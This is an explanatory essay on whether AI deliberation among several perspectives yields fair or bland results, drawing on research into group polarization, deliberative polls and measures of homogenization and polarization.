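# Does AI Deliberation Among Several Perspectives Produce Fair Results or Bland Agreement?

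## What is multi-perspective AI deliberation, and what would make its results fair or bland?

In multi-perspective AI deliberation, large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, consider a question from several points of view and produce a joint answer. Some systems have several copies of a model exchange messages, while others have one model read what many people have written and draft a text on behalf of all of them. Developers recommend these systems for checking facts, weighing policies and finding common ground among citizens, and expect several viewpoints to give a more balanced result than one.

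Agreement is easy to mistake for balance, though. Participants who start far apart may end up agreeing because they found terms both sides can accept, because one side gave way, or because the model drifts to the same position whatever views its instructions assign. Researchers who study human discussion met this problem long before language models existed, in juries, citizens' assemblies (groups of citizens chosen by lot who learn, discuss and adopt joint recommendations) and deliberative polls (surveys of a random sample of people before and after balanced briefing and moderated small-group talk). Some of their measures work just as well on AI deliberation.

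### Three kinds of system

In multi-agent debate, each agent is a running instance of a language model that reads messages and writes its own. Du, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate*, had agents answer a question separately, read one another's answers and revise over several rounds. They tested this on arithmetic, chess moves and biographical facts, which have checkable answers. Others have since given the agents roles. Duke University's *using an ai council to improve reasoning verification and decision making* (2026) recommends including a subject expert, a skeptic, an equity and accessibility reviewer and a final synthesizer. The search company Perplexity offers a simpler arrangement called Model Council. According to Design Compass' *Perflexity Model Council, combining answers from multiple AIs* (2026), it runs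 one question through three models at once, and a separate model merges their answers and shows where they differ.

Simulated publics also consist of agents, but each agent has a persona, a described role or person that it must speak as. *Plurals* (Ashkinaze, Fry and colleagues, 2024) is a software library that picks a respondent from the American National Election Studies, a survey of US citizens, and turns that person's demographics and political stances into instructions for an agent. A company might use it to test a work-from-home memo on simulated employees before real ones see it. *KITA AI* (Mayoral-Macau, Lai and colleagues, 2026) is a similar tool for policymakers, designed around needs that United Nations officials described. It simulates people whom a policy would affect, gives each a demographic identity and an ethical outlook, and has them debate. If they fail to agree, the tool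 reports that as a finding.

An AI mediator is a model that turns real people's written views into a joint statement. *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2026) describes one example, Google DeepMind's Habermas Machine.

These designs differ in whose views they represent. Agents that debate an arithmetic problem do not represent anyone. An agent given a persona represents people who never took part and cannot object. A mediator writes a statement based on the views of participants, who can read it and reject it.

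### Why builders expect several perspectives to help

One argument comes from Condorcet's jury theorem, an eighteenth-century result about majority votes. Suppose each adviser answers a yes-or-no question correctly with probability *p*, where *p* is above one half, and the advisers err independently. The majority is then right more often than any single member, and its probability of being right approaches 1 as the panel grows. With *p* = 0.7, a majority of three is right 78% of the time, a majority of five 84% and a majority of seven 87%.

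*A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers* (Fujie, 2026) shows that the chance of visible disagreement among advisers also approaches certainty as the panel grows. When the advisers are less than 80% accurate, this chance rises faster than the majority's reliability. In the panel of seven just described, at least one adviser dissents from the majority 92% of the time. Disagreement is therefore normal in a healthy panel, and if a large panel of moderately accurate advisers is nearly always unanimous, there is reason to doubt their independence.

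Independence is the weak point for language models. Fadel, Fahs and colleagues (2026), in *Redundancy Is Not Independence*, point out that instances of one model start with the same leanings, and that once they talk, one agent's reply becomes the next one's input. Discussion may improve the individual answers, but it removes the independence the theorem requires. The theorem also assumes that a correct answer exists, which is not true of many political questions.

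For contested questions, builders rely on a different argument. Ashkinaze and colleagues doubt that any model can have a neutral "view from nowhere", so they prefer to include several identifiable viewpoints and let users choose how these interact. Mediators can also be defended on procedural grounds. The Habermas Machine picks its statement by simulating an election among many drafts, and Tessler and colleagues consider this transparent because designers can inspect and change the rule that determines how opinions count.

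All of these arguments except the one from voting assume that agents respond to the views they encounter. *12 Angry AI Agents* (2026), which uses twelve agents to restage a film about a jury, calls this an empirical claim that nobody had carefully tested.

### What "fair" can mean

The weakest requirement for fairness is that every view is heard. Wu and Bodhwani (2026), in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, call this Overton pluralism and give the example of a city deciding whether to expand its car-free streets. Some residents want a broad expansion, some want exemptions, and some want to keep current access. An answer meets this requirement if it covers the positions that people actually support. Variety alone is not enough, because a model can also generate positions that nobody holds. Mayoral-Macau and colleagues note that a perspective left out of the roster cannot enter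 the debate later.

Stray (2025), in *A Practical Definition of Political Neutrality for AI*, proposes judging whether a view has received a proper hearing by asking the people who hold it. Under this test, called "maximum equal approval", as many people as possible on each side should say that the answer fairly includes their perspective, and the same percentage of each side should say so. An answer that satisfies 80% of one side and 40% of the other fails this test, even if most people overall are content with it.

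A stricter standard requires the output to represent views in proportion to their support. Suppose 50% of residents want the broad expansion, 30% want the exemptions and 20% want no change. A proportional panel would argue for no change a fifth of the time, while a panel that only gives every view a hearing might do so a third of the time. Accurate overall proportions can still hide large errors within groups. In an example adapted from Wu and Bodhwani, 80% of tenants and 20% of owners favor a proposal, and the two groups are the same size. If the model swaps the two groups' views, it still correctly reports 50% support overall while misrepresenting both groups.

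Neither a hearing nor proportion settles what to decide. A decision may be fair in the further sense that it meets a stated standard of justice, and Chaki, Gourru and Velcin (2026), in *Beyond Arrow's Impossibility*, write several such standards as formulas for a hospital that must share out scarce care. Let *U* be the benefit to each patient, on a scale from 0 to 1:

- The utilitarian standard maximizes the sum of all the *U*s.
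- The Rawlsian standard, after the philosopher John Rawls, maximizes the smallest *U*.
- The egalitarian standard minimizes inequality among the *U*s, as the Gini coefficient measures it.
- The prioritarian standard maximizes a weighted sum in which gains to disadvantaged people count for more.

In a hypothetical case with three patients, allocation A gives them benefits of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.2, allocation B gives 0.8, 0.5 and 0.5, and allocation C gives 0.4 each. A is best by the utilitarian standard, with a sum of 2.0. B is best by the Rawlsian standard, because its worst-off patient gets 0.5. C is best by the egalitarian standard, although every patient would do better under B. If the third patient is disadvantaged and their benefit counts double, B is also best by the prioritarian standard, with 2.3 to A's 2.2. Chaki and colleagues call a problem non-degenerate when no single allocation is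 best by every standard. In such a problem, calling a result "fair" is meaningless unless the standard is named.

Mediators face the same choice when they decide which draft to show. Tessler and colleagues report that a predecessor of the Habermas Machine could weigh all participants' preferences equally or follow a Rawlsian rule and consider only the participant who disagreed most. The two rules could produce different joint statements from the same opinions.

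### What "bland" can mean

The complaint that AI deliberation is bland also covers separate faults. One is homogenization, a fall in the range of opinion within a group, whatever position the group reaches. Fadel and colleagues explain that a panel meant to catch errors needs members whose disagreement carries information, and that a simulated public must keep a range of views to resemble a real one. Once every agent holds the same stance, polling the group reveals no more than polling one agent.

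Homogenization is not always a fault, however. When agents debate an arithmetic problem, the aim is to converge on the right answer. And if nearly all the residents in the streets example wanted the same thing, a panel with a narrow range of opinion would represent them accurately.

A text can also be bland because it has lost relevant facts and reasons. In *The Deliberative Illusion*, Wan, Wu and colleagues (2026) use the term "factual attrition" for the loss of such facts over rounds of discussion. To measure it, they break the background of an issue into short, checkable statements, give different statements to different agents, and count how many still appear in the agents' messages after each round. In one discussion of universal basic income, the agents began with concrete evidence and conditions and ended with general claims. Agents may agree because they have combined the evidence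 or because they have dropped it, and a count of final votes doesn't show which.

Mediators are prone to blandness for a separate reason. Every specific commitment in a joint statement gives somebody grounds to reject it, so seeking the widest endorsement favors vague statements. Tessler and colleagues found the Habermas Machine's statements informative in small groups, but they warn that optimizing for endorsement in large groups might yield "short, bland statements that say little of substance."

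The remaining fault is that the result falls back to the model default, the position a model tends to take on a question whatever persona it has. In *Measuring Model-Specific Alignment Drift in LLM-Based Opinion Dynamics*, Djurdjevac Conrad, Pokutta and Schütte (2026) repeatedly surveyed ten agents on subsidies for electric cars without letting them read one another. This is a solo control, a run without discussion. The standard deviation of the agents' opinions began at 0.47 on a scale from −1 to +1, then fell to 0.14 for agents running on Claude Opus 5 and rose to 0.60 for those on GPT-4.1. Persuasion did not cause these changes, because nobody had argued with the agents. The wording of the persona matters a good deal here, since agents with firmly committed personas all kept their assigned side when left alone, in each of the five models tested this way.

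A default position may be detailed, well argued and even correct, but it is bland in the sense that the perspectives made no difference to it.

### Measuring where a group ends up

Luskin, Sood and colleagues, in *Deliberative Distortions?*, devised exact measures of how opinions move in deliberative polls. They place each participant's view on a scale from 0 to 1, where 0 is full opposition, 0.5 is neutral and 1 is full support. They then describe the group by its mean and its standard deviation, which measures how far members typically are from the mean. The standard deviation is 0 when all members agree and reaches its maximum of 0.5 when half are at 0 and half at 1.

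> Homogenization = standard deviation before − standard deviation after
>
> Polarization = change in the mean, counted positive if it moves toward the extreme that was nearer at the start

A group that starts at a mean of 0.6 polarizes if its mean rises, and one that starts at 0.4 polarizes if its mean falls. Homogenization is negative when views spread out. Polarization is negative when the mean moves toward or past the middle, which Luskin and colleagues call moderation.

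Suppose six agents start at 0.2, 0.2, 0.5, 0.9, 0.9 and 0.9. The mean is 0.6 and the standard deviation is about 0.32. Here are four ways their discussion might end.

| Final positions | Homogenization | Polarization |
|---|---|---|
| All six at 0.5 | 0.32 | −0.1 |
| All six at 0.9 | 0.32 | +0.3 |
| Nobody moves | 0 | 0 |
| Two at 0, one at 0.6, three at 1 | −0.13 | 0 |

If all six agents end at 0.5, supporters and opponents have both given ground. If all end at 0.9, the supporters have not moved and everyone else has joined them. Homogenization is the same in both cases, and either could be reported as six agents reaching consensus. To distinguish a compromise from a victory for one side, we also need to know how the mean moved. In the last row, two hostile camps have formed, which newspapers would call polarization, but the mean is still 0.6, so polarization in the technical sense is zero.

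When no agent changes its position, both measures are zero, but the discussion has not necessarily failed. Each agent may now be able to state the other side's case. *The Deliberative Deficit* (Flechtner, 2026) borrows the term meta-consensus from political science for a shared understanding of how considerations bear on the choice, which people can have while still disagreeing sharply about what to do. Measuring attitudes on a scale does not detect this shared understanding.

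Luskin and colleagues also measure domination, meaning how far a group's average view moves toward the views its socially advantaged members held at the start. They look at men, the better educated and the better off. The term describes only the direction of movement and does not imply bullying. Suppose the six participants were people and the two at 0.2 were the wealthy ones. The settlement at 0.5, which looked like an even compromise, would count as domination of 0.1, because the group's average moved 0.1 toward their starting view. Agents have no income or schooling of their own, so the measure applies to them only through the people they represent.

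Every figure for homogenization is limited by how much the group's views differed at the start. Flechtner compared groups of five agents with citizens' assemblies on the same topics and found that, without personas, the agents began with roughly a third of the human diversity of views. A small loss of diversity in such a group may only mean that the agents mostly agreed from the start.

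## Why do like-minded groups grow more extreme when they talk?

In many experiments, discussion among people who already lean the same way has moved them further in that direction. Psychologists first found this effect, now called group polarization, while studying risk.

### From the risky shift to a general claim

In 1961 James Stoner, a master's student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, compared the risks people would accept alone with those they would accept as a group. His participants were male graduate students of industrial management. Sunstein (2000), in *Deliberative Trouble?*, reports that twelve of the thirteen groups moved toward greater risk-taking. For instance, when asked for the lowest probability of financial soundness they would accept, the groups agreed on a lower figure than their median member had given beforehand. The members' private opinions also moved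 toward risk. Other researchers soon repeated the result with groups of men and groups of women, and named it the "risky shift".

The name "risky shift" was too narrow, because groups reliably became more cautious on some questions, such as whether to marry or whether to board a plane despite severe abdominal pain. In Stoner's own data, the largest shifts toward risk came on questions where members had favored risk from the start. Answers that began near the middle of the scale moved little or not at all. Discussion seemed to strengthen whatever lean the group already had.

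The same thing happens with political and moral attitudes. *Samtal om svenskan* (Lindell, Strandberg and colleagues, 2018) credits Serge Moscovici and Marisa Zavalloni with the first discussion of group polarization, in 1969, and David Myers and George Bishop with showing soon afterwards that opinions grow more extreme when like-minded people talk. Sunstein describes one of Myers and Bishop's studies, in which white Americans discussed whether white racism was responsible for the conditions that Black Americans faced in cities. Those who leaned toward prejudice rejected the idea more firmly after talking to one another, and those who leaned the other way accepted it more firmly. This widened the gap between the two groups, and each group also became more united.

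Sunstein, a legal scholar, used these findings to make a general claim about democracy. He had found almost no discussion of them in law, economics or political science, where many writers assumed that deliberation improves judgment. He argued that people who deliberate together can be expected to end up with a stronger version of the view they already favored. He considered this one of the most robust patterns in research on deliberating bodies. Polarizing here means moving further toward one end of the scale in use, so a group can polarize without its members becoming extremists.

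Sunstein also distinguishes a change in a group's joint decision, which he calls a choice shift, from a change in what its members privately think afterwards. Psychologists often treat the two as one effect. They usually occur together, but a group can vote for something more extreme, or more moderate, than its members go on to believe.

### Persuasive arguments

One explanation is that members hear more reasons for one side than the other. Suppose three neighbors discuss a proposed tram line, and each neighbor's support equals the share of the reasons they know that favor it.

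| Neighbor | Reasons for | Reasons against | Support before |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | less noise, lower fares | cost | 0.67 |
| Ben | cleaner air | cost | 0.50 |
| Chloe | safer streets, more customers for shops | cost | 0.67 |

Their average support is 0.61. They then tell one another everything they know, so all three know five reasons for the line and one against. Support rises to five sixths, or 0.83, which is higher than any of the three had at the start.

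Nobody in this example lied or reasoned badly. Sunstein considers it rational to change one's mind when the most numerous and convincing arguments point one way. But the reasons for the tram were scattered among the three people, so each reason was new to somebody, while all three already knew the only objection. Lindell and colleagues add that members of such groups treat the information they hear as if it represented a range of views, and do not notice that it favors one side.

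In the same example, if a fourth person brings four new objections, the group has five reasons on each side and support falls to 0.5. If all three neighbors had instead known all six reasons from the start, each would have begun at 0.83 and the conversation would have changed nothing. Copies of one language model have all learned from the same text, so on this account alone they should not change one another's views very much unless their instructions give them different reasons to start with.

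### Social comparison

The other explanation is that people want to be seen, and to see themselves, as on the admired side of a question, which can make a group more extreme even if no one offers a new reason. In a group that admires boldness, a member who doesn't yet know what the others think has to guess, and picks a position that seems bold enough by comparison.

Suppose three members choose 0.6, 0.7 and 0.8, and each believes 0.5 is typical. They then learn that the group's average is 0.7. The member at 0.6 no longer looks bold and moves to 0.75. That raises the average to 0.75, so the member at 0.7 is now below it and has a reason to move too.

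This differs from ordinary conformity, which is also powerful. In Solomon Asch's experiments on judging the length of lines, people erred less than 1% of the time under normal conditions and 36.8% of the time when the rest of the group gave the same wrong answer. But someone at 0.6 who was only conforming would have stopped at the group's average of 0.7. Conformity narrows the spread of opinion, and Sunstein argues that it cannot by itself explain why the average becomes more extreme.

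### Evidence for each mechanism

Allan Teger and Dean Pruitt tested the two explanations in 1967 by letting people learn one another's positions without any discussion. People still shifted toward risk, about half as much as they did with discussion. Sunstein points out that positions also carry information, so this result doesn't mean that half the effect comes from comparison and half from arguments. Someone who learns that everyone else favors a gamble may conclude that the others know something, and move for that reason, without thinking about reputation.

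Experiments with divided groups provide evidence that arguments help shift opinion. When researchers put together three people from each of two opposite extremes, the groups moved toward the center, as expected if each half gave the other reasons it had not heard. They moved most on obscure facts, such as how far below sea level the town of Sodom lies, less on matters of taste, and least on well-known public questions like capital punishment. People have usually heard both sides of the capital punishment debate already, so discussion gives them few new arguments. On factual questions, a group is also likely to move toward the right answer if a member knows it.

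Social ties also affect polarization, in ways that are harder to explain by arguments alone. Groups polarize more when members think of themselves as belonging together, and still more when there is a rival group. They polarize less when members sit further apart, although seating does not change the reasons anyone has. But friendship can also affect which arguments the group hears, because people who like each other dissent less and so raise fewer objections.

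Both mechanisms therefore have support, and in most real discussions they would work together. Sunstein mentions another possibility, though he knew of no direct test of it. People may understate their views when they are alone, for fear of seeming extreme, and say what they think once others agree with them. If so, some apparent shifts in opinion are people becoming more candid about views they already held.

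### The Colorado experiment

Sunstein later helped test the claim on live political issues, in a study that Sunstein (2009) dates to 2005. For *What Happened on Deliberation Day?*, Schkade, Sunstein and Hastie (2007) recruited 63 citizens from two Colorado cities, predominantly liberal Boulder and predominantly conservative Colorado Springs. Participants met in small groups with people from their own city to discuss global warming, affirmative action and civil unions for same-sex couples. Schkade and colleagues compared their views before and after the discussions, including opinions given anonymously.

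On all three issues, the people from Boulder became more liberal and the people from Colorado Springs became more conservative. Diversity of opinion within the groups fell significantly, and the division between the two cities grew significantly. On the measures that Luskin and colleagues use, this is both homogenization and polarization. An observer of a single group would have seen people reaching agreement, but could not have known that the same process was increasing the division between the cities.

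The anonymous answers also became more extreme and less diverse, so participants were not just trying to look good to their neighbors. This does not settle which mechanism was at work, since people can adjust their views to fit their self-image as well as their public image.

The experiment was small. Members of a group influence one another, so each group counts as one independent case, and there were far fewer than 63 groups. There were no mixed groups for comparison, and participants had no balanced briefing. Group members also shared a political identity, which tends to strengthen polarization. *When Deliberation Produces Extremism* (Schkade, Sunstein and Hastie, 2010) describes them as self-identified liberals and conservatives. Schkade and colleagues expected real deliberation to produce the same result "unless safeguards and careful procedures are introduced." Researchers in Finland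 later tested the effects of such procedures.

### Like-minded groups with a briefing and a moderator

In *Deliberation within and across Enclaves*, Grönlund, Herne and Setälä (2013) describe an experiment on immigration that they ran in the Turku region in 2012. They scored people's attitudes from 0 (against immigration) to 14 (in favor) and left out those near the middle. The 207 participants then met either in like-minded groups or in mixed groups of four restrictive and four permissive members. Every group had a briefing on basic facts, a trained moderator, and written rules that asked members to respect other opinions and justify their own. The session lasted four hours, including lunch. A control group of 369 people only filled in the surveys.

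| Starting view | Setting | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restrictive | Like-minded group | 5.05 | 5.73 | +0.7 |
| Restrictive | Mixed group | 4.33 | 6.12 | +1.8 |
| Restrictive | Surveys only | 4.21 | 4.70 | +0.5 |
| Permissive | Like-minded group | 10.44 | 10.73 | +0.3 |
| Permissive | Mixed group | 9.95 | 9.90 | −0.1 |
| Permissive | Surveys only | 10.06 | 9.55 | −0.5 |

Restrictive participants became more permissive even when they talked only to people who shared their view, which is the opposite of what happened in Colorado Springs. Three weeks later their average had risen again, to 6.15. Grönlund and colleagues concluded that the norms of deliberation curb polarization.

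The control group complicates this conclusion. People selected for strong views tend to score closer to the middle when surveyed again, partly because no survey measures opinion perfectly. Restrictive and permissive people who discussed nothing both moved 0.5 toward the middle. Like-minded discussion added only about 0.2 to that shift among restrictive people, while permissive groups moved 0.3 away from the middle, which means they polarized by about 0.8 points relative to the control group. The experiment is therefore good evidence that restrictive groups did not polarize under these conditions, but much weaker evidence that permissive groups did not.

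The table can also be read as showing that discussion favored the permissive side wherever the participants began. Restrictive members of mixed groups moved a long way, while permissive members hardly moved. Grönlund and colleagues consider whether deliberation filters out arguments based on prejudice. Who attended may also have mattered. The researchers invited 183 people from each side, but only 86 restrictive people came, compared with 121 permissive people. The restrictive people who stayed away held stronger views than those who came. Restrictive participants with an immigrant in their group also moved about 0.8 points further in the permissive direction than the other factors in the analysis would predict.

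Although the share of correct answers to questions about immigration rose from 43% to 63%, with similar gains in like-minded and mixed groups, learning more did not predict a change of attitude. The type of person did not predict it either. Lindell, Bächtiger and colleagues (2017), in *What drives the polarisation and moderation of opinions?*, found that participants who became more extreme and those who became more moderate had similar socioeconomic, cognitive and emotional profiles.

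### Testing the rules themselves

Every group in the immigration experiment had rules and a moderator, so the experiment could not show what effect these had. In a later Finnish experiment, Lindell and colleagues had 187 Finnish speakers discuss the status of Swedish in Finland, a divisive subject because Finnish-speaking pupils have to study Swedish at school. All the groups were like-minded, but half had discussion rules and a moderator, while the other half talked freely.

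The rules required members to let everyone speak, listen with respect, give reasons and stay open to other views. The moderator stepped in only if the conversation stalled or lost focus, or if somebody clearly broke a rule. In a like-minded group, the moderator also has to get members to examine their own arguments and consider that people outside the room may have good grounds for disagreeing, which is hardly necessary in a mixed group.

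The groups that talked freely tended to polarize, and the moderated groups did not. *Do discussions in like-minded groups necessarily lead to more extreme opinions?* (Strandberg, Himmelroos and Grönlund, 2019) reports the same contrast from a study of face-to-face and online discussions about a linguistic minority. This contrast is the most direct evidence that procedure matters, because all the groups were like-minded and were randomly assigned to talk with or without the rules. It does not show which part of the procedure prevented polarization. Lindell and colleagues deliberately tested the rules and the moderator together, so written rules might not be enough without someone to apply them.

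### Moderation without a moderator

Groups can also become more moderate without such help. In *Deliberation in Group Decisions*, Jachimowicz and Puppe (2025) gave each of 216 people ten points, each worth €0.50, to keep or donate to a local refugee organization. Participants first chose alone. They then joined groups of three, chatted anonymously for up to 15 minutes and voted on how much each member would keep. Finally, they chose alone again. Some groups had only "selfish" members, who had kept more than six points in their first choice, and others had only "generous" members, who had kept fewer than six.

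| Group | Points kept, alone | Group vote | Points kept, alone again |
|---|---|---|---|
| Like-minded, selfish | 9.04 | 7.19 | 8.58 |
| Like-minded, generous | 2.94 | 3.42 | 2.86 |
| Mixed | 6.16 | 5.51 | 6.08 |

Selfish people in like-minded groups voted to keep almost two points fewer than they had kept alone. The generous groups also moved slightly toward the middle, but by too little to rule out chance. Once alone again, participants returned to roughly where they had started. *Deliberation and Polarization*, a 2026 account of the same experiment, calls deliberation a temporary depolarizing mechanism.

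Sunstein described this gap between a joint decision and private opinion. If members had convinced one another, their later choices should have stayed closer to the group's vote, so Jachimowicz and Puppe take the reversal as evidence against the persuasive-arguments account in this setting. They think members voted for what seemed socially appropriate. Fairness was the most common argument in the chats, and some selfish members hid how much they had kept at first. Selfish groups also kept less when the vote had to be unanimous (6.8 points on average) than when the median vote decided (7.6).

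Social comparison can explain both this result and the Colorado one. People move toward the position that others will approve of. For a committed liberal among liberals, that position may be more extreme than their own, but for someone dividing money in front of strangers it is probably near an even split, so the same motive pulls them toward the middle. However, the experiment was a weak test of whether selfish groups grow more extreme, because they started at 9.04 on a scale that ends at 10 and had hardly any room to do so.

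### Which conditions make the difference

A moderated discussion with rules is the best-supported condition, because the Finnish language experiment varied whether groups had a moderator and rules while keeping them like-minded. The case for balanced information is less direct. It follows from the persuasive-arguments account and fits the results of deliberative polls. Sunstein noted early on that groups given balanced materials in these polls did not polarize systematically, and Luskin and colleagues have since examined this in far more data. The immigration experiment cannot isolate the effect of the briefing, because it supplied a briefing, rules and a moderator together.

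Identity probably matters too. The participants in Jachimowicz and Puppe's experiment were strangers who did not know how the groups had been put together, but Sunstein expects the largest shifts in groups that meet repeatedly under a political label and have little contact with outsiders. None of these experiments covers months of such meetings, so the results from a single session may understate what happens in a party branch or an activist network.

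Whether a shift is a fault depends on how it came about. *Internal dynamics at work* (Lindell, 2023) notes that some theorists see polarization as a possible sign that participants have worked out what they really want. Lindell holds that an opinion change is suspect when it comes from group pressure or a biased set of arguments. Sunstein himself defends some like-minded discussion, because mixed groups tend to give the least weight to members with low social status. These members may need to talk among themselves before they can develop their case and have it heard elsewhere.

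## Why do deliberative polls mostly avoid polarization and conformity?

In a deliberative poll, small groups of strangers talk about politics for a day or more. Many participants change their minds, but unlike the groups in Boulder and Colorado Springs, they mostly don't become more extreme or more alike. The political scientist James Fishkin of Stanford University developed the method to find out what the public would think about an issue if people had the time and information to consider it properly.

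### The procedure

*Is Deliberation an Antidote to Extreme Partisan Polarization?* (Fishkin, Siu and colleagues, 2021) describes the steps of America in One Room, a deliberative poll held in Dallas in September 2019. NORC, a survey organization at the University of Chicago, recruited a national random sample of 526 registered voters. Organizers of deliberative polls pay participants and cover their travel and lodging, which gives people with little interest in politics a reason to come. Before seeing any materials, the participants rated 47 policy proposals from 0 (strongly oppose) to 10 (strongly favor).

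Participants then received a briefing with the strongest evidence-based arguments for and against each proposal. An advisory committee and subject experts with opposing views checked it for balance.

In Dallas, the organizers randomly assigned people to groups of about 13, which stayed together all weekend. Each group had a moderator, who made sure members considered the arguments on both sides, invited them to add their own, and gave no hint of a personal opinion. Group discussions alternated with 90-minute plenary sessions, where panels of competing experts answered questions the groups had agreed on. Neutral fact-checkers answered further questions. No one ever asked a group to vote or reach agreement.

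Just before leaving, participants confidentially filled in the same questionnaire again. A control group of 844 voters answered both surveys but received no briefing and joined no discussions.

Fishkin and colleagues note that in earlier polls that tested the parts of the process separately, people who received only the information changed their opinions little or not at all. Mailing everyone the briefing and skipping the weekend would be cheaper, but it probably wouldn't have the same effect.

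### Results from 21 polls

Luskin, Fishkin and colleagues applied their measures of homogenization, polarization and domination to 21 deliberative polls. Eleven took place in the United States, five in Britain, two across the European Union, and one each in China, Australia and Bulgaria. Sixteen were face to face and five were online. The 5,736 participants discussed 139 policy issues, from crime to electricity supply, in 372 small groups. Most groups discussed several issues, so the researchers treated each group's opinions on each issue as a separate case, for a total of 2,601.

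| Measure | Average | Share of cases where it occurred |
|---|---|---|
| Homogenization | 0.013 | 59.5% |
| Polarization | −0.022 | 45.4% |
| Domination by men | 0.008 | 46.4% |
| Domination by the better educated | −0.013 | 44.7% |
| Domination by the better off | 0.000 | 48.5% |

Homogenization was more common than its opposite, but very weak. Luskin and colleagues illustrate its size with a group of twenty whose views range from 0.2 to 1. If one member moves from 0.2 to 0.3, another moves from 1 to 0.9, and the other eighteen don't change, the group homogenizes by 0.015, which is more than the polls' average. The six agents in the opening section who all ended up on one position homogenized by 0.32, about 25 times that average.

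The average for polarization is negative, so groups moved slightly toward the middle overall. The effect in the table is a little smaller than it would be if five members of a group of twenty each moved 0.1 toward the middle.

These figures are small even though participants changed their answers. The average participant's answer moved by 0.203, which is most of a step on a five-point scale from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". Some of these changes canceled out within groups, but a group's average position still moved by 0.092 in one direction or the other.

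The average change is near zero largely because groups moved in opposite directions. Polarization occurred in 45.4% of cases, or nearly 1,200. A rough calculation from the published averages suggests that these groups moved about 0.08 toward the nearer extreme, while the groups that moderated moved about 0.10 away from it. Luskin and colleagues leave open why the direction differed. They did find that groups whose views became more alike also tended to polarize, with a correlation of 0.358, so the combination seen in Colorado sometimes occurs in deliberative polls too.

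The domination figures bear on an older objection from the political scientist Arthur Lupia. In *The problems of deliberative polls*, which criticized the claims made for an EU-wide poll called Tomorrow's Europe, Lupia warned that gender and class often affect who interrupts and who defers, so deliberation can amplify social inequalities. In the 21 polls, however, advantaged and disadvantaged members moved toward each other, and the advantaged generally moved further. For example, the better educated moved 0.057 toward the others' side, and the less educated moved 0.023 toward theirs. This does not prove that everyone received equal respect, since a person can be interrupted repeatedly without changing their mind. Luskin and colleagues cite separate research by Alice Siu, which found that advantaged and disadvantaged participants spoke for about the same length of time.

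Lupia also complained that advocates of deliberative polls did not share their data, so outsiders could not verify their claims. Luskin and colleagues have since put their data in a public archive, as have Fishkin and colleagues. Outside checks are still useful because Fishkin is an author of both studies and directs the Stanford center that promotes the method.

### Social pressure and weighing the merits

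Luskin and colleagues think discussion can change opinions in two ways. One is through social dynamics, such as people's wish for approval and the influence of articulate, assertive speakers, who are less likely to be poor or poorly educated. When these pressures drive a discussion, homogenization, polarization and domination should all be common and strong.

The other way is by weighing the merits, which means comparing arguments and evidence with an open mind. This should bring people closer to the opinions they would hold with unlimited information and time to think, which may lie in any direction. Someone who has heard only one side's news may start out with too extreme a view, and will moderate. Someone who has never thought about pension reform may have chosen the middle of the scale by default, and may move outward after learning what is at stake. This outward move counts toward polarization,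 although there is nothing wrong with it. If about as many opinions start out too mild as too extreme, the changes cancel and the averages come out near zero.

Because the averages were near zero, Luskin and colleagues infer that participants were largely weighing the merits. The results are good evidence against strong social pressure that regularly pushes groups toward extremes or toward the views of the well-off. They are weaker evidence that participants reasoned well, because nobody can observe what a person would think with unlimited information or check whether participants moved closer to it. People who answered the questionnaires carelessly would also show plenty of individual movement and little overall pattern.

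### Three features of the design

Studies of other kinds of discussion give much less consistent results. *Beyond Polarization* (Goyal, Gelauff and colleagues, 2026) cites a review of eighty papers, about half of which reported that deliberation increased polarization and about half that it reduced it. Luskin and colleagues suggest that deliberative polls do better than many other formats because of three features.

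The groups make no joint decision. Asking a group for consensus pushes its members toward the same view, and even a majority vote gives them a reason to join the side that seems to be winning.

Participants also don't declare their overall positions during the deliberation. Moderators discourage statements such as "I prefer this policy" and encourage claims about consequences, such as "this policy would raise rents." There are no votes or shows of hands. Some polls included a confidential survey halfway through, but participants never learned the results. These precautions make sense because people in Teger and Pruitt's experiment shifted after merely learning one another's positions. Participants can still guess where others stand from the arguments they make, so the precautions reduce social comparison but don't eliminate it.

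Finally, the organizers draw a random sample and assign its members to groups at random. Each group is a small cross-section of the public, so its members are likely to bring arguments from several sides. The sampling never works perfectly, and Luskin and colleagues acknowledge that too few men, young people, less educated people, and people who know or care least about the topic attend. If people who avoid political argument stay at home, the polls may mainly show how deliberation affects those who are comfortable with argument.

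All three features plausibly help, but we cannot tell from the 21 polls how much each one matters, because nobody varied the features one at a time and the polls also had briefings, moderators and expert panels. Comparing the polls with citizens' assemblies or juries would not settle the question either, because those bodies differ in many other ways. Luskin and colleagues call for experiments that change single features. The Finnish experiment on the status of Swedish was such an experiment, but it tested moderation and discussion rules, which are not among the three.

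### Partisan divisions in America in One Room

Random groups in many of these polls would have started with an average near the middle of the scale. America in One Room was a harder test because it took place shortly before the 2020 presidential primaries and included many proposals that already divided the country. Fishkin and colleagues concentrated on 26 of the 47 proposals. On each, most Republicans with an opinion were on one side and most Democrats with an opinion were on the other. At least 15% of Republicans had chosen one end of the scale, and at least 15% of Democrats had chosen the opposite end.

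The parties' average positions moved closer together on 22 of the 26 proposals. These are some of the largest changes, on the scale from 0 to 10:

| Proposal | Republicans | Democrats | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Admit fewer refugees | 7.05 → 4.72 | 3.30 → 2.39 | 3.75 → 2.33 |
| Make undocumented immigrants return home before applying to live in the US | 7.90 → 5.32 | 3.30 → 2.44 | 4.60 → 2.88 |
| Continue DACA, which protects some immigrants who came as children | 4.64 → 6.11 | 8.74 → 9.25 | 4.10 → 3.14 |
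| Give every newborn a bond to use from age 18 | 2.68 → 1.35 | 6.82 → 3.51 | 4.14 → 2.16 |
| Raise the federal minimum wage to $15 | 3.26 → 2.57 | 8.31 → 6.34 | 5.05 → 3.77 |
| Rejoin the Trans-Pacific Partnership, a trade agreement | 4.24 → 6.15 | 7.16 → 8.56 | 2.92 → 2.41 |

Republican support fell from 79% to 40% for making undocumented immigrants return home first, and Democratic support fell from 62% to 21% for the newborn bonds. The control group changed very little.

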